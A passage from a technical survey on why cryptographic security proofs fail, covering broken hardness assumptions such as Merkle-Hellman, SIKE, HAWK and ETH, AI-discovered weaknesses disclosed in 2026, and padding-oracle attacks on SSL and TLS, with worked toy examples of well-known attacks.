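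Even the idealized proofs may apply to a different transform from the one in use. Chiesa and Orrù (2025) point out that theorists usually assume oracles with large inputs and outputs, whereas real hash functions are built from components of fixed size. They analyze a version of the transform based on an ideal permutation of fixed size, which is closer to real designs but still an idealization. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft internet specification, sets out how to encode the prover's messages before hashing them. A common standard should leave programmers fewer chances to make mistakes like those Trail of Bits found.

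### How much the counterexamples matter

Canetti and colleagues could not agree on what their result meant, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Ran Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction. He noted that breaking every real version of a scheme whose proof assumed that the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard might not give the attacker a way to solve that problem, so the link to a well-studied assumption would be lost. Oded Goldreich accepted random-oracle proofs only as a sanity check. He thought that a scheme that fails should be thrown out, but that passing is no evidence of security. He advised researchers to leave such proofs out of their papers as long as people misunderstood them.

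Shai Halevi wanted standards to use schemes with random oracle proofs rather than schemes with no proof, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks. But it bothered him that he could not explain why the method had worked so well. Some of the schemes might be insecure, with attacks that were hard to find, though he thought this would become less likely the longer the schemes survived. He also wanted to see "less artificial" examples of the method failing.

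Seventeen years later, the schemes in use had survived. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The random oracle model*, argued that there was no evidence that a protocol is weaker in practice because its proof needs a random oracle. They gave several examples where designers had introduced new weaknesses by changing a protocol to avoid random oracles. Designers who accept random oracles can also make some protocols less dependent on random number generators, which may be faulty. Koblitz and Menezes are more suspicious of proofs that idealize the group, such as one for Bluetooth pairing that missed a simple attack.

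The 2025 attack is the sort of example Halevi asked for, although people disagree about how natural it is. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the paper exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. He thought it extended a known problem to situations slightly less weird but "still highly contrived". Khovratovich and colleagues found it "very concerning" that a standard protocol fails, and wanted researchers to examine the other protocols in use.

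The contrived part of their attack is the circuit, which an attacker may be able to supply. The identification schemes that Fiat and Shamir had in mind are built on specific mathematical problems and do not run programs chosen by an attacker. Neither do OAEP and full-domain hash, so the attack gives little reason to distrust them, and the defense by Koblitz and Menezes still looks sound for schemes of this kind. The defense is much weaker for systems that prove general computations. They are designed to accept almost any program, including the fairly small one that computes a hash function, and the random oracle proof does not cover the programs that the attacks use.

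## Hardness assumptions that turned out false

A security proof can be correct and tight, with no idealized hash function, and still guarantee nothing if the problem it relies on turns out to be easy. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard only because skilled people have tried to solve them and failed.

### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes. It used the subset sum problem, also called the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case could also be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

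Some lists are easy, however, such as (2, 3, 7, 14, 30), in which each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. If the total is 23, the 30 is too large, and the 14 must be included because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so the 7 must be included too, because the 2 and 3 add up to only 5. That leaves 2, so the 3 is left out and the 2 is included. The receiver keeps an easy list secret and publishes a disguised version of it.

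1. The receiver picks a modulus larger than the sum of the list, here 61, and a multiplier, here 17.
2. The receiver multiplies each secret number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 61. The results, (34, 51, 58, 55, 22), are the public key.
3. To encrypt the bits 10110, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits 34 + 58 + 55 = 147.
4. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the 17 because 17 × 18 leaves 1 when divided by 61. The result leaves 23, which is 2 + 7 + 14, so the bits are 10110.

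An eavesdropper sees a total and a list with no obvious order. A list of a hundred numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to try.

In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the scheme without solving the subset sum problem. His attack looks for a multiplier and a modulus that turn the public list back into an easy one. In the example, 18 × 34 is 612, which is ten times 61 with 2 left over. Because the leftover is small, 18/61 (about 0.2951) is only slightly larger than 10/34 (0.2941). The leftovers for 51 and 58 are also small, so 18/61 is only slightly larger than 15/51 (0.2941) and 17/58 (0.2931) too. Fractions with unrelated denominators rarely lie so close together. At realistic sizes the first few secret numbers are tiny compared with the modulus, so the fractions lie much closer still, and an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra finds the right numerators efficiently.

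The attacker does not need the receiver's own numbers, since any fraction between 5/17 and 13/44 works here. One such fraction is 23/78. Multiplying the public list by 23 and taking remainders modulo 78 gives (2, 3, 8, 17, 38), which is also easy. The same operation turns the ciphertext 147 into 27, which is 2 + 8 + 17, so the bits are again 10110.

The NP-hardness of subset sum did not protect the Merkle-Hellman scheme because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and every Merkle-Hellman key is an easy case in disguise. Nobody had proved that breaking the scheme would solve subset sum in general. Merkle and Hellman had also suggested repeating the disguise several times, but Ernest Brickell broke that version in 1984. Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko showed that lattice reduction also solves subset sum for most random lists of numbers, if the numbers have enough digits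 for the length of the list.

### Extra information in SIKE and multilinear maps

SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition to choose encryption that resists quantum computers. It used elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation, and the points can be added together like numbers. An isogeny is a map from one such curve to another that preserves addition. Bob starts from a public curve, follows a secret path of small isogenies with three choices at each step, and publishes the curve where he ends up. Finding a path between two given curves is called the isogeny problem, and the best known algorithms for it take exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

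Alice also takes a walk. To reach their shared secret, she has to repeat her walk starting from Bob's curve, which requires knowing where his map sends two particular points. Bob therefore publishes the images of those points. Every point in a large group is a combination of the two, so anyone can work out what Bob's map does to the whole group. The group contains none of the points that determine his walk, apart from zero, so publishing the images seemed harmless. But in 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the images weakened some variants in which one walk was much longer than the other.

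In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the images to recover Bob's walk. Their attack treats a pair of curves as a two-dimensional surface and relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997.

1. Guess the next step of Bob's walk.
2. Use the guess and the two published images to construct a map that starts from a pair of curves.
3. Compute where the map leads. If the guess is right, Kani's theorem implies that it leads to another pair of curves. If the guess is wrong, it almost certainly leads to a surface that does not split into two curves.
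4. Keep the right guess and go on to the next step.

The secret in SIKE's smallest version was a walk of 137 steps, and there are about 2²¹⁷ such walks. An attacker who can test each step separately needs only a few hundred guesses, although the real attack has to guess the first few steps together. Castryck and Decru's program found the key in about an hour on a single processor core, and an improved version took about ten minutes. NIST had advanced SIKE to another round of evaluation less than a month before the attack was published. The attack at first used a known property of SIKE's starting curve, but within weeks other researchers had extended it to any starting curve.

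The attack on SIKE did not refute its security proof. The proof shows that breaking SIKE is at least as hard as recovering a path given the images of two points, but that problem turned out to be easy. The general isogeny problem, which does not supply the images, is still unsolved, and the signature scheme SQIsign relies on its hardness.

Multilinear maps failed in a similar way. From 2013, researchers proposed several constructions that let anyone add and multiply hidden numbers and then test whether the result was zero. Cryptographers could have used them to make many things they did not otherwise know how to build, including a way for a large group to agree on a key in one round of messages. Each construction relied on new assumptions specific to it. But when the hidden result was zero, the test also produced a number that depended on the secrets, and an attacker with enough of these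 numbers could recover the secrets by linear algebra. By 2016, attacks of this kind had broken the key agreement protocols built from the leading constructions.

### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK, the signature scheme whose extra security claims Dao refuted, also lost much of its resistance to key recovery. Its security rests on the lattice isomorphism problem. In a two-dimensional example, combinations of the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1) reach every point of the ordinary square grid. The public key gives only the arrows' squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3. To recover the secret key, an attacker has to find combinations of the arrows that have length 1, which means solving 5x² + 6xy + 2y² = 1 in whole numbers. Two solutions are x = 1, y = −1 and x = 1, y = −2. HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, poses the same kind of problem in 512 dimensions.

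A grid has symmetries, which are ways of moving it onto itself. Some are trivial, such as reversing every arrow. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a nontrivial symmetry would permit an attack, but they had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found one.

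The symmetry speeds up the search for short vectors, reducing the expected number of steps to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains impractical against larger keys, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security. Longer keys would remove most of the reason for choosing HAWK over its rivals, and the designers withdrew the scheme.

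HAWK had by then been under expert review for two years, while the model found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on organizing the work. One AI agent examined the decisive idea and rejected it as infeasible before a second agent made it work. Human reviewers could have missed the attack for the same reason, since they knew from the earlier theorem what to look for, so two years without an attack was weaker evidence of HAWK's security than it seemed.

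### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI refuted a much broader assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, ETH was the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

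OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by one of its models on October 26, and Anthropic published another within hours. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new bound as 2^(c·n/√(log n)) for a constant c. The gain over exhaustive search grows extremely slowly, because √(log n) reaches 10 only when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, and no computer could store a larger formula.

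The result removes the support for every lower bound that assumed ETH, but most cryptographic proofs never assumed it. They assume that a particular problem, such as factoring or LWE, is hard on randomly chosen cases, whereas ETH was about the worst cases of 3-SAT. A subexponential algorithm can also still be far too slow to use in practice. Subexponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, and RSA users compensate with longer keys.

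*Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that the speedup extends to the many other problems that can be rewritten as 3-SAT, though it treats the new algorithms as unlikely to be practical. For cryptographic problems, the rewriting usually adds more work than the speedup removes. Strassle and Subercaseaux show that if a computer can check a guessed solution in t steps, another can find a solution in time subexponential in t. But checking a guess at a 256-bit secret exponent on an elliptic curve takes hundreds of point additions, each with thousands of elementary steps. Because t is so much larger than 256, this method is slower than trying every exponent.

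More specialized methods do better, at least in theory. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses short keys because nobody knew a subexponential algorithm for finding discrete logarithms, the secret exponents, on a general curve without a quantum computer. Within a week of the refutation, preprints by Akshima and colleagues and by Kaarelson described such algorithms. A third preprint, posted in November by Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren, describes one that needs no random choices. It prompted social media posts claiming that ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, had been broken.

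Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, checked the claim that ECDSA had been broken by applying the November algorithm to P-256, a standard 256-bit curve. One step alone needs much more work than the best conventional attack, which takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Kanno therefore found no reason to change the estimate of P-256's security, but did not rule out a faster version of the algorithm. The assumption that these discrete logarithms take exponential time has turned out false for very large keys, where its failure has no practical effect.

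### Quantum algorithms for lattices

Lattice cryptography had a false alarm in August 2026. Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired the quantum algorithm for factoring, posted a draft that claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Researchers had already reduced LWE to this problem, so an efficient algorithm for it could have undermined LWE too. The reductions that designers use to justify their schemes can also help attackers find other problems whose solution would break those schemes.

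Nine days later, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that Simon's algorithm could not work. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), they showed that it discards so much of its data that the rest does not let anyone determine even the last bit of the secret noticeably better than by guessing. A better analysis of the same algorithm therefore could not make it work. The refutation still holds after Simon revised his paper in October.

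On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that works, but only in theory. It attacks module lattices, which underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standardized versions of Kyber and Dilithium. Plain LWE in 256 dimensions needs a table of 65,536 random numbers. The structured version needs only 256, because each row of the table is the previous one shifted by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around. For example, the row after (a, b, c, d) is (−d, a, b, c). ML-KEM arranges such tables in a square with two, three or four on each side. This structure makes keys much shorter, and the algorithm exploits it.

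The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For row length n and a fixed number k of tables per side, its running time is n to the power of a constant times log n, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. Setting n = 256 and ignoring the constant gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, but this figure is misleadingly low because the exponent also depends on k and the omitted factors are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

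CIRG also pointed out that the speedup appears as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and add tables to increase security. The panel expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the work needed at the sizes people use. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme. Others have used the refutation of ETH to get slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices without a quantum computer.

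### The disclosures of December 2026

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed different discoveries, which affected the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The next day NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

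Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the schemes that secure internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so better programming would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

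The statement does not name the affected schemes. On December 6, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries break those schemes or only weaken them.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) tried to infer from the NSA's advice which schemes are affected. The agency told organizations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but still accepted RSA as a stopgap, so he concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The advice could therefore have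 been the same without any new attack, so it is weak evidence about which schemes are affected.

The disclosures have also affected the research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026, updated December 7) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the labs stop their AI cryptography research and has proposed rules for resuming it. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American labs are not the only ones looking.

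### Added structure, hybrids and replacement

In several of these cases, people had studied a general problem for years, but the scheme depended on a special version that few had examined. SIKE's designers could cite years of failed attempts to find paths between curves, but most of those attempts had not used the extra points. Any reductions remained valid, but they did not show that the special version was hard.

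Designers have good reasons to add structure. The extra points allowed Alice and Bob to reach the same secret, and the repeated rows make ML-KEM's keys short. Public-key encryption always needs some structure, because the receiver needs a trapdoor. AES, which has no trapdoor, held up better against the model that broke HAWK. Anthropic reported an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it works only on a version with seven of the ten rounds and requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Structure does not explain every failure, though. ETH was about 3-SAT formulas in general, and the cause of the weaknesses disclosed in December is not public.

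Avoiding structure is not a complete defense either. The post-quantum schemes rest on several different problems.

| Scheme | Purpose | Problem it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Encryption | Module-LWE (structured) |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Module-LWE and a related lattice problem |
| FN-DSA (draft) | Signatures | NTRU lattices |
| FrodoKEM | Encryption | Plain LWE |
| HQC | Encryption | Decoding error-correcting codes |
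| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Properties of hash functions |

FrodoKEM is the cautious choice among the lattice schemes because it has no algebraic structure, and Anthropic's algorithm does not apply to it. But Simon's claim, if correct, would have applied most directly to plain LWE, the problem FrodoKEM relies on. A designer who wants protection against both kinds of attack needs a scheme that is not based on lattices.

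A hybrid provides this by combining two schemes. In a hybrid key exchange, the two parties run both schemes and hash the two secrets together to get the key for their messages. An attacker has to break both schemes to find that key. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in combination with X25519, a key exchange based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. When SIKE was broken three years later, X25519 still protected recorded connections from the test against ordinary computers. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older algorithm, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

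Combining two schemes protects data only as well as the stronger scheme does. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, connections that pair X25519 with ML-KEM may already depend mostly on ML-KEM. Two schemes that rely on the same problem can also fail together, so CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and wants NIST to standardize a wider range of designs.

CIRG also advises building systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility, rather than faith in any single algorithm, the real measure of readiness. Replacing a signature scheme works only once verifiers stop accepting the old one, since until then an attacker can still use forged signatures. Replacing an encryption scheme protects only future messages. An eavesdropper who recorded earlier ones can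 decrypt them once the old scheme is broken, unless the sender used a hybrid whose other component is still secure.

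## Padding attacks on SSL and TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL, encrypts most web traffic. From 1998 on, researchers repeatedly found ways to decrypt SSL and TLS traffic without breaking a cipher or solving a hard mathematical problem. They altered encrypted messages and watched how the server reacted. A padding oracle is any behavior that reveals whether a decrypted message was correctly formatted. It gives an attacker only one bit per message, but an attacker who sends enough messages can recover the text.

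### Decrypting one byte at a time

A block cipher such as AES encrypts exactly 16 bytes at a time. Older versions of TLS handled longer messages with cipher block chaining (CBC), in which the sender XORs each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block, or with a starting value for the first block, and then encrypts the result. To decrypt, the receiver runs the cipher backward on a block and XORs the output with the previous ciphertext block. Anyone who flips a bit in one ciphertext block therefore flips the same bit in the next block of the decrypted message.

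The sender adds padding because the message has to fill whole blocks. In TLS, the padding is one byte of value 0, two bytes of value 1, three bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiver reads the last byte to find out how much padding to remove, and should check that the other padding bytes match it.

In 2002 Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, showed how to decrypt a block by using the receiver's reaction to bad padding.

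1. Put a block of random bytes in front of the target block, and send both to the receiver.
2. Change the last byte of the random block until the receiver accepts the padding, which takes at most 256 tries. The decrypted text then almost certainly ends in 0.
3. XOR that byte with the last byte of the ciphertext block that originally preceded the target. The result is the last byte of the message block.

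Suppose the receiver accepts the padding when the attacker's byte is 00101110. Since the XOR gave 0, the cipher's own output must also end in 00101110. If the original preceding block ended in 01100101, the message byte is 00101110 ⊕ 01100101 = 01001011, the code for the letter K.

To find the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte to 00101111, so that it decrypts to 1, and varies the second-to-last byte until the receiver accepts two 1s. Occasionally the receiver accepts the first attempt because the text happens to end in longer valid padding. The attacker can detect this by changing another byte and trying again.

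Each byte takes 128 tries on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 tries and never many more than 4,096, while guessing an AES key could take 2¹²⁸.

The attack works however strong the cipher is. CBC has a proof of IND-CPA security, but an IND-CPA adversary never sees how a receiver reacts to a ciphertext. Vaudenay also examined HCBC, a newer mode with a proof against chosen-plaintext attack. When HCBC was built in one natural way, the padding oracle also revealed part of the secret key. He saw no contradiction with the proof, because its model did not give the attacker a padding oracle.

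### A proof without padding

TLS also uses a MAC to detect tampering. In the CBC versions, the sender computes a tag for the message, appends it, adds the padding and encrypts everything. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, showed that this order can be insecure even when the encryption is IND-CPA secure and the MAC is secure. Encrypting first and then computing the tag on the ciphertext is safe with any such encryption and MAC.

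The encryption in Krawczyk's counterexample encodes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then XORs the result with secret random bits. An attacker flips the first two bits of the ciphertext. If the first message bit is 1, the pair changes from 01 to 10 or the reverse, which still decodes to 1, so the MAC tag is correct and the receiver accepts the message. If the bit is 0, the pair becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts, even though the encryption has perfect secrecy on its own and nobody can forge the MAC.

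He then proved that the TLS order is secure with CBC, and concluded that the implementations in use were safe. Ten years later, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton pointed out in *Tag Size Does Matter* that the proof covers a variant TLS does not use, in which the message fills whole blocks, the tag fills exactly one, and there is no padding. In that variant, a receiver can reject an altered message only because the tag is wrong. Padding adds a second possible reason, invalid padding, and the MAC cannot prevent this because the sender computes the tag before adding the padding. Krawczyk had warned that "seemingly innocuous" changes to the encryption could be fatal, and the extra encoding in his counterexample is much like padding.

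### Errors that took different times

Vaudenay did not consider his attack very practical against TLS. Any error ends the session, and the next session has a new key, so an attacker gets only one guess at the last byte per session, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right. TLS also encrypts its error messages. However, TLS 1.0 had separate error codes for bad padding and a bad tag, and OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) warns that an attacker who could read the server's error log could learn which error occurred without decrypting the message. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, was more exposed because it sent the padding error unencrypted and often let the session continue.

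A year later, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues overcame both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, had started to send the same error message for padding errors and MAC errors. But it skipped the MAC check when the padding was wrong, so it reported padding errors sooner. The researchers increased the time difference by sending the longest messages TLS allows, which take longest to check. Padding errors then took 21.57 milliseconds on average, and MAC errors 23.63.

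The researchers got around the new keys by attacking a password that the user's email program sent at the same position in every session. Outlook Express logged in separately for each mail folder, so a user with five folders who checked for mail every minute opened 300 sessions an hour. If the password was a dictionary word, the attacker had a 50% chance of finding it after 166 sessions, or about half an hour. For a block of random bytes, the attacker needed 4,239 sessions to have the same chance. The attacker had to be close to the server on the network and able to alter traffic, and the connection had to use CBC. Outlook preferred another cipher, so the researchers configured their server to offer only CBC.

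Some people blamed OpenSSL's programmers. Canvel and colleagues replied that the protocol itself was at fault for creating so many opportunities for mistakes, and proposed adding the padding before computing the tag. The designers of TLS 1.1 kept the old order. They told programmers to compute a tag even when the padding is wrong, so that padding errors and tag errors take essentially the same time to process. Incorrect padding doesn't show where the message ends, so the receiver should compute the tag as if there were no padding.

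The standard acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, but added that "it is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". TLS 1.2 repeated the passage in 2008. Böck observes in a talk on these attacks that the passage tells programmers to fix the timing, then that the recommended method doesn't quite do so.

### The second proof and Lucky Thirteen

In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton published a proof that includes the padding. It covers TLS 1.1 and 1.2 and gives a stronger guarantee than IND-CCA, since it also limits what an attacker can learn about a message's length. The proof requires a long enough tag. With the 80-bit tags that an extension to TLS 1.2 allowed, an attacker could have told an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". The ordinary tags of 160 bits or more were safe. The proof also requires all decryption errors to look alike, in timing as well as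 content.

Two years later AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that real systems did not meet the second condition. They measured the timing difference that the standard had dismissed. Their attack uses the fact that HMAC with SHA-1, a common MAC in TLS, calls the hash's compression function four times for inputs of up to 55 bytes and five times for inputs of 56 to 119 bytes. The input consists of 13 bytes of header information and the message. The attacker sends blocks that decrypt to 64 bytes, with the target block last. The receiver removes the padding and a 20-byte tag, and computes a tag for the rest.

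| End of the decrypted text | Padding removed | Input to the MAC | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding | 0 bytes | 13 + 44 = 57 bytes | 5 |
| A single 0 | 1 byte | 13 + 43 = 56 bytes | 5 |
| Two 1s | 2 bytes | 13 + 42 = 55 bytes | 4 |

A slightly faster error therefore indicates that the text ends in two 1s. (Longer valid padding has the same effect but is much less likely.) The attacker has to get two bytes right at once, which can take 65,536 attempts, and can then find the other 14 bytes one at a time, as in Vaudenay's attack. If the header had been 12 bytes long, a single 0 would also have produced a faster error, and 256 attempts would have been enough to start.

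One call takes less than a microsecond. AlFardan and Paterson needed about 128 measurements of each combination to detect such a small difference, even with the attacker on the same local network as the server. The attack therefore needed 2²³ sessions (more than eight million), which they estimated would take 64 hours. They tested parts of the attack on TLS but did not run all of it. A malicious script in the victim's browser could open the sessions automatically and control the position of a login cookie, which would reduce the number of sessions to about 8,000 per byte. The attack was much more practical against DTLS, a variant for applications such as internet calls, because an error there does not end the session.

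The 2011 theorem remained true, as AlFardan and Paterson explain on their website, but TLS implementations did not satisfy its assumption even when programmers followed the standard's advice. Another group had independently noticed the same timing difference but considered it too small to measure over a network.

Adding random delays does not help much, because an attacker can take more measurements and average the delays out. OpenSSL and other projects instead released patches that removed the timing difference. AlFardan and Paterson did not think the attack was a significant danger to ordinary users, but they recommended abandoning CBC in TLS.

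### POODLE

*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) described an attack that did not depend on timing. It targeted SSL 3.0, which TLS had replaced in 1999. According to Google's blog post announcing the attack, *This POODLE bites* (2014), nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0. They also retried failed connections with older protocol versions, so an attacker who controlled the network could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0.

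SSL 3.0 specifies only the last byte of the padding. The other bytes can have any value, and the MAC does not cover them, so the receiver cannot tell whether somebody has changed them. If the padding fills a whole 16-byte block, the receiver checks only that the last byte is 15.

The attacker arranges for an unknown byte of a login cookie to fall at the end of a block, and replaces the padding block with a copy of that block. The server accepts the message if the last byte of the decrypted copy is 15, which happens about once in 256 attempts. The attacker then recovers the cookie byte by XORing 15 with the last byte of the ciphertext block before the copy and the last byte of the one before the original. The attacker moves the next unknown byte into position by making the web address, which comes before the cookie, one character shorter and the request body, which comes after it, one character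 longer.

Recovering a 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests. The attacker must be able to alter the victim's traffic and run a script in the victim's browser, and both sides must still accept SSL 3.0. Making all errors look alike would not help, because the attacker only needs to see whether the server accepts the message. Möller and colleagues found no reasonable workaround and recommended disabling SSL 3.0. Where that was impractical, they proposed that browsers mark each retry with a special value so an updated server could refuse an unnecessary fallback.

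### The same problem in RSA

The first padding attack on SSL targeted its public-key encryption and was published four years before Vaudenay's paper. At the start of a connection, the client could choose a random secret and send it to the server encrypted with RSA. Before encrypting the secret, the client put the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes and another 0 in front of it. Many cryptographers saw chosen-ciphertext attacks as a theoretical concern, because they imagined an attacker who could obtain complete decryptions. The attack in Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) needed only a server that reported whether the decrypted message had the correct format.

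His attack exploits the malleability of RSA. Multiplying the ciphertext of m by sᵉ gives the ciphertext of s·m modulo N. If the server accepts this ciphertext, s·m modulo N must begin with 0 and 2, so it lies in a known range.

In a toy decimal version, let N = 9991 and let the valid messages be the numbers from 200 to 299. The attacker tries multipliers in turn, and the first one the server accepts is 40. Then 40m must lie between 10,191 and 10,290, which is N plus a valid message, so m is 255, 256 or 257. The attacker next tries 79, which the server also accepts. Multiplying the three candidates by 79 and dividing by N leaves remainders of 163, 242 and 321. Only 242 is valid, so m is 256.

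With real keys, the attack typically takes about a million messages. In Bleichenbacher's tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. An attacker can record a connection, recover its secret later by querying the server, and then decrypt everything sent over it. The attacker can also use this method to produce signatures with the server's key.

The attack encouraged people to adopt OAEP. In 2001, Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* showed that the standard version of RSA-OAEP could be even easier to attack. The padded message is one byte shorter than the modulus N, so the decrypted number should begin with a zero byte. The receiver checks this before checking the OAEP padding. If an attacker can tell which check failed, each answer roughly halves the range of possible messages. Recovering a message takes about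 1,100 queries for a 1,024-bit key and about 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key.

In the IND-CCA game, the challenger rejects every invalid ciphertext in the same way, so the OAEP proof does not cover an attacker who can distinguish the two failures. The standard required identical error messages, but Manger pointed out that a spelling mistake in one of them, or a detailed log, would be enough to tell the failures apart. Timing was another risk, because many programs would hash an optional label between the two checks. The attacker chooses the label, so they could make it 10 megabytes long and "do the attack with a wristwatch". Hashing the label before decryption removes this delay, though smaller differences can remain.

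### DROWN, ROBOT and Marvin

TLS kept the older RSA padding for compatibility. When a server found a badly formatted secret, it was supposed to substitute a random one and continue, so that the connection would fail later like any other failed connection. Programmers had trouble following this rule exactly.

In 2016 Nimrod Aviram and colleagues published DROWN, an attack that used servers still supporting SSL 2.0, a version from 1995. The weakest encryption in SSL 2.0 had only 40 secret bits, so an attacker could try them all and find out how the server had treated the padding. If a server used the same RSA key for TLS, the attacker could then decrypt modern connections, even when the user's own software was fully up to date. To decrypt one connection, the researchers needed about 1,000 recorded connections and $440 of rented computing.

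In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that Bleichenbacher's attack still worked, with small changes, against servers at companies including Facebook and PayPal. They named their version ROBOT, for "Return of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat". Some servers sent identical error messages but still leaked information by closing the connection differently or not answering at all. The researchers demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key. Six years later Hubert Kario of Red Hat described the Marvin attack, which used more careful statistics to find timing differences in several libraries that people had considered fixed. He recommended that people stop using the old padding for encryption.

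### Removing the vulnerable modes

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped both CBC and RSA encryption of the shared secret. The two sides now agree on a secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as Asecuritysite's *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains, so the server has no RSA padding to check. For messages, TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption, such as GCM. The receiver verifies the authentication tag before using any decrypted text, and rejects the message if it has been altered.

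In 2001, Krawczyk had already recommended the remedy of encrypting before authenticating, and TLS 1.2 had offered authenticated encryption since 2008. But in a January 2013 survey of 200,000 websites, cited by AlFardan and Paterson, only 11.4% supported TLS 1.2. An extension published in 2014 let older versions authenticate the ciphertext, but both the client and the server had to support it.

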